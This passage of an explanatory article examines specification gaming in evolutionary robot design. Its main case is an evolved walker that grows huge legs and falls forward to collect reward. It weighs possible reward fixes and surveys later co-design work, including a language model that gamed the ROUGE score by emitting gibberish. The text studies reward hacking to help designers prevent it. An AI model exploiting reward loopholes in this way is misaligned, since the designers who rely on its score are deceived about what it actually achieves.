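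The reward in that example correctly marks the behavior as bad. In Ha's case the reward favored the fall during training, and the situation didn't change afterward. Including some bad experts in training would have shown the agent that following an expert doesn't always earn reward, but more varied terrain wouldn't have corrected Ha's walker, because the same fall works on every course. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues classify the first problem as a robustness failure, whereas the fall is a failure of specification.

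### What would have stopped the fall?

Limiting the leg dimensions, as Ha did, is the simplest fix. The margin is wide, since legs would have to be about six times longer than his maximum before falling earned as much reward as standing still. The designer needs to know only roughly how big a sensible walker is, without having to define walking.

Limits influence the design, since many of Ha's learned legs ended up at the minimum width, but they don't have to reduce performance. In *Co-design of Embodied Neural Intelligence via Constrained Evolution*, Wang, Benes and colleagues (2022) let users set the range within which each body part can change, because uncontrolled optimization may produce a shape the user didn't want. In one example, a creature reached 228% of its original reward when all its dimensions could change and 253% when only its legs could.

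A larger fall penalty would be less reliable. If it were 400 points instead of 100, a walker with legs 37 times the original length that landed just short of the exit would drop from about 256 points to −44. But a walker with legs 38 times the original length would still score 357, because its hull would pass the exit in the air. The larger penalty would also discourage ordinary walkers from attempting the course, because one that covered 90% of it and then fell would score much worse than one that never moved.

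Rewarding foot contact could increase the reward for falling, because both feet stay on the ground in the idealized fall and the walker would collect the bonus all the way down. Rewarding each step would not reward that fall, but it might encourage stepping on the spot. In a similar case on Krakovna's list, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it.

Krakovna and colleagues note that extra rewards of this kind can change which behavior scores best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based bonus depends on the change in some quantity, so going around in a loop earns nothing overall. Gym's distance term works this way, but a bonus per step doesn't. A rule requiring alternating steps would also penalize Ha's successful hopper.

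Another option is to measure the rear foot's progress instead of the hull's, so that the idealized fall would earn nothing for distance. But this resembles the change Krcah made, and a long-legged walker might learn to drop its hull and throw its feet forward.

Sims's handicap looks more promising. The scoring could subtract one leg length from the distance covered, which would cancel the gain from a simple fall. An ordinary walker would lose only about 10 points. A tall walker that took one giant stride before falling would still benefit from its height, so some of the incentive would remain.

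Penalizing leg area seems like an obvious way to discourage enormous legs. Ha did this in his experiment with smaller legs, using the factor 1 + log(original leg area / new leg area), but only within the 75% limits. The last row of the table is hypothetical and shows what could happen without those limits, assuming a natural logarithm.

| Leg area (× original) | Factor | What a 100-point penalty becomes |
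|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (Ha's smallest legs) | 3.5 | −353 |
| 1 | 1 | −100 |
| 2.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.06 (most the limits allow) | −0.12 | +12 |
| 37 | −2.6 | +261 |

Legs that are 37 times as long but the same width have 37 times the area. This makes the factor negative, so the walker gains points for falling and loses them for moving forward. It would score highest by toppling backward. If it went off the left edge of the course, 140 units behind the start, its ordinary total would be about −120, and multiplying by the factor would make that about +314.

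The same rule would not penalize a tall walker with thin legs. Legs that are 37 times as long and 1/37 as wide have the same area as the originals, so the factor stays at 1 and the fall keeps its full score. Subtracting a fixed penalty for leg length would avoid both problems if the penalty were larger than the reward the extra length could add.

### Body and controller design since Ha

Researchers still often judge a body and its controller by a single total reward. The method in *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026) designs a body, fixes its shape, runs the controller and then uses the total reward to improve both. The researchers test it on twelve tasks, three of which involve walking.

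*Beyond Task Reward* (Zhang, 2026) describes two simulated robots, each designed together with its controller, that earned 10.58 and 10.60 points but depended on their controllers to very different degrees. Neither exploited a loophole, so this isn't specification gaming, but it shows that bodies that work very differently can earn nearly the same score. Similarly, a walk and a fall can both earn about 359.

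The method in *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) can apply some reward terms only to the body's design and others only to the controller's training. A designer could use this to penalize long legs without multiplying the reward for walking, which would avoid the change of sign in the table.

*LACE-CRAFT* (2026) revises the reward as well as the body. This could make gaming easier, because a candidate might score better only because its reward changed. The system therefore compares candidates on a fixed measure of the task. It also keeps replays of their behavior. Krcah used replays to discover that a tenfold improvement in his jumping score did not come from jumping.

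In *RoboMoRe* (2025), a language model proposes both robot bodies and reward formulas. The researchers add reward terms for spinning and bouncing to get robots that roll and jump. Ha, by contrast, gave rolling as an example of a solution that a designer might not want.

Krakovna's list now also includes language models. In one entry, a model trained to summarize text by maximizing ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with reference summaries, produced gibberish. The problem is similar to the one with Ha's walkers. ROUGE was a reasonable guide to the quality of ordinary summaries, but it was a poor guide for the unusual text that training produced.

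Ha's case is weaker evidence for another concern about advanced AI, which is that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this makes careful specification more important as algorithms improve. Ha didn't report using a better algorithm when the walker learned to fall. He gave the search more freedom to change the body, and that was enough for a fairly simple method from 1992 to find a loophole.
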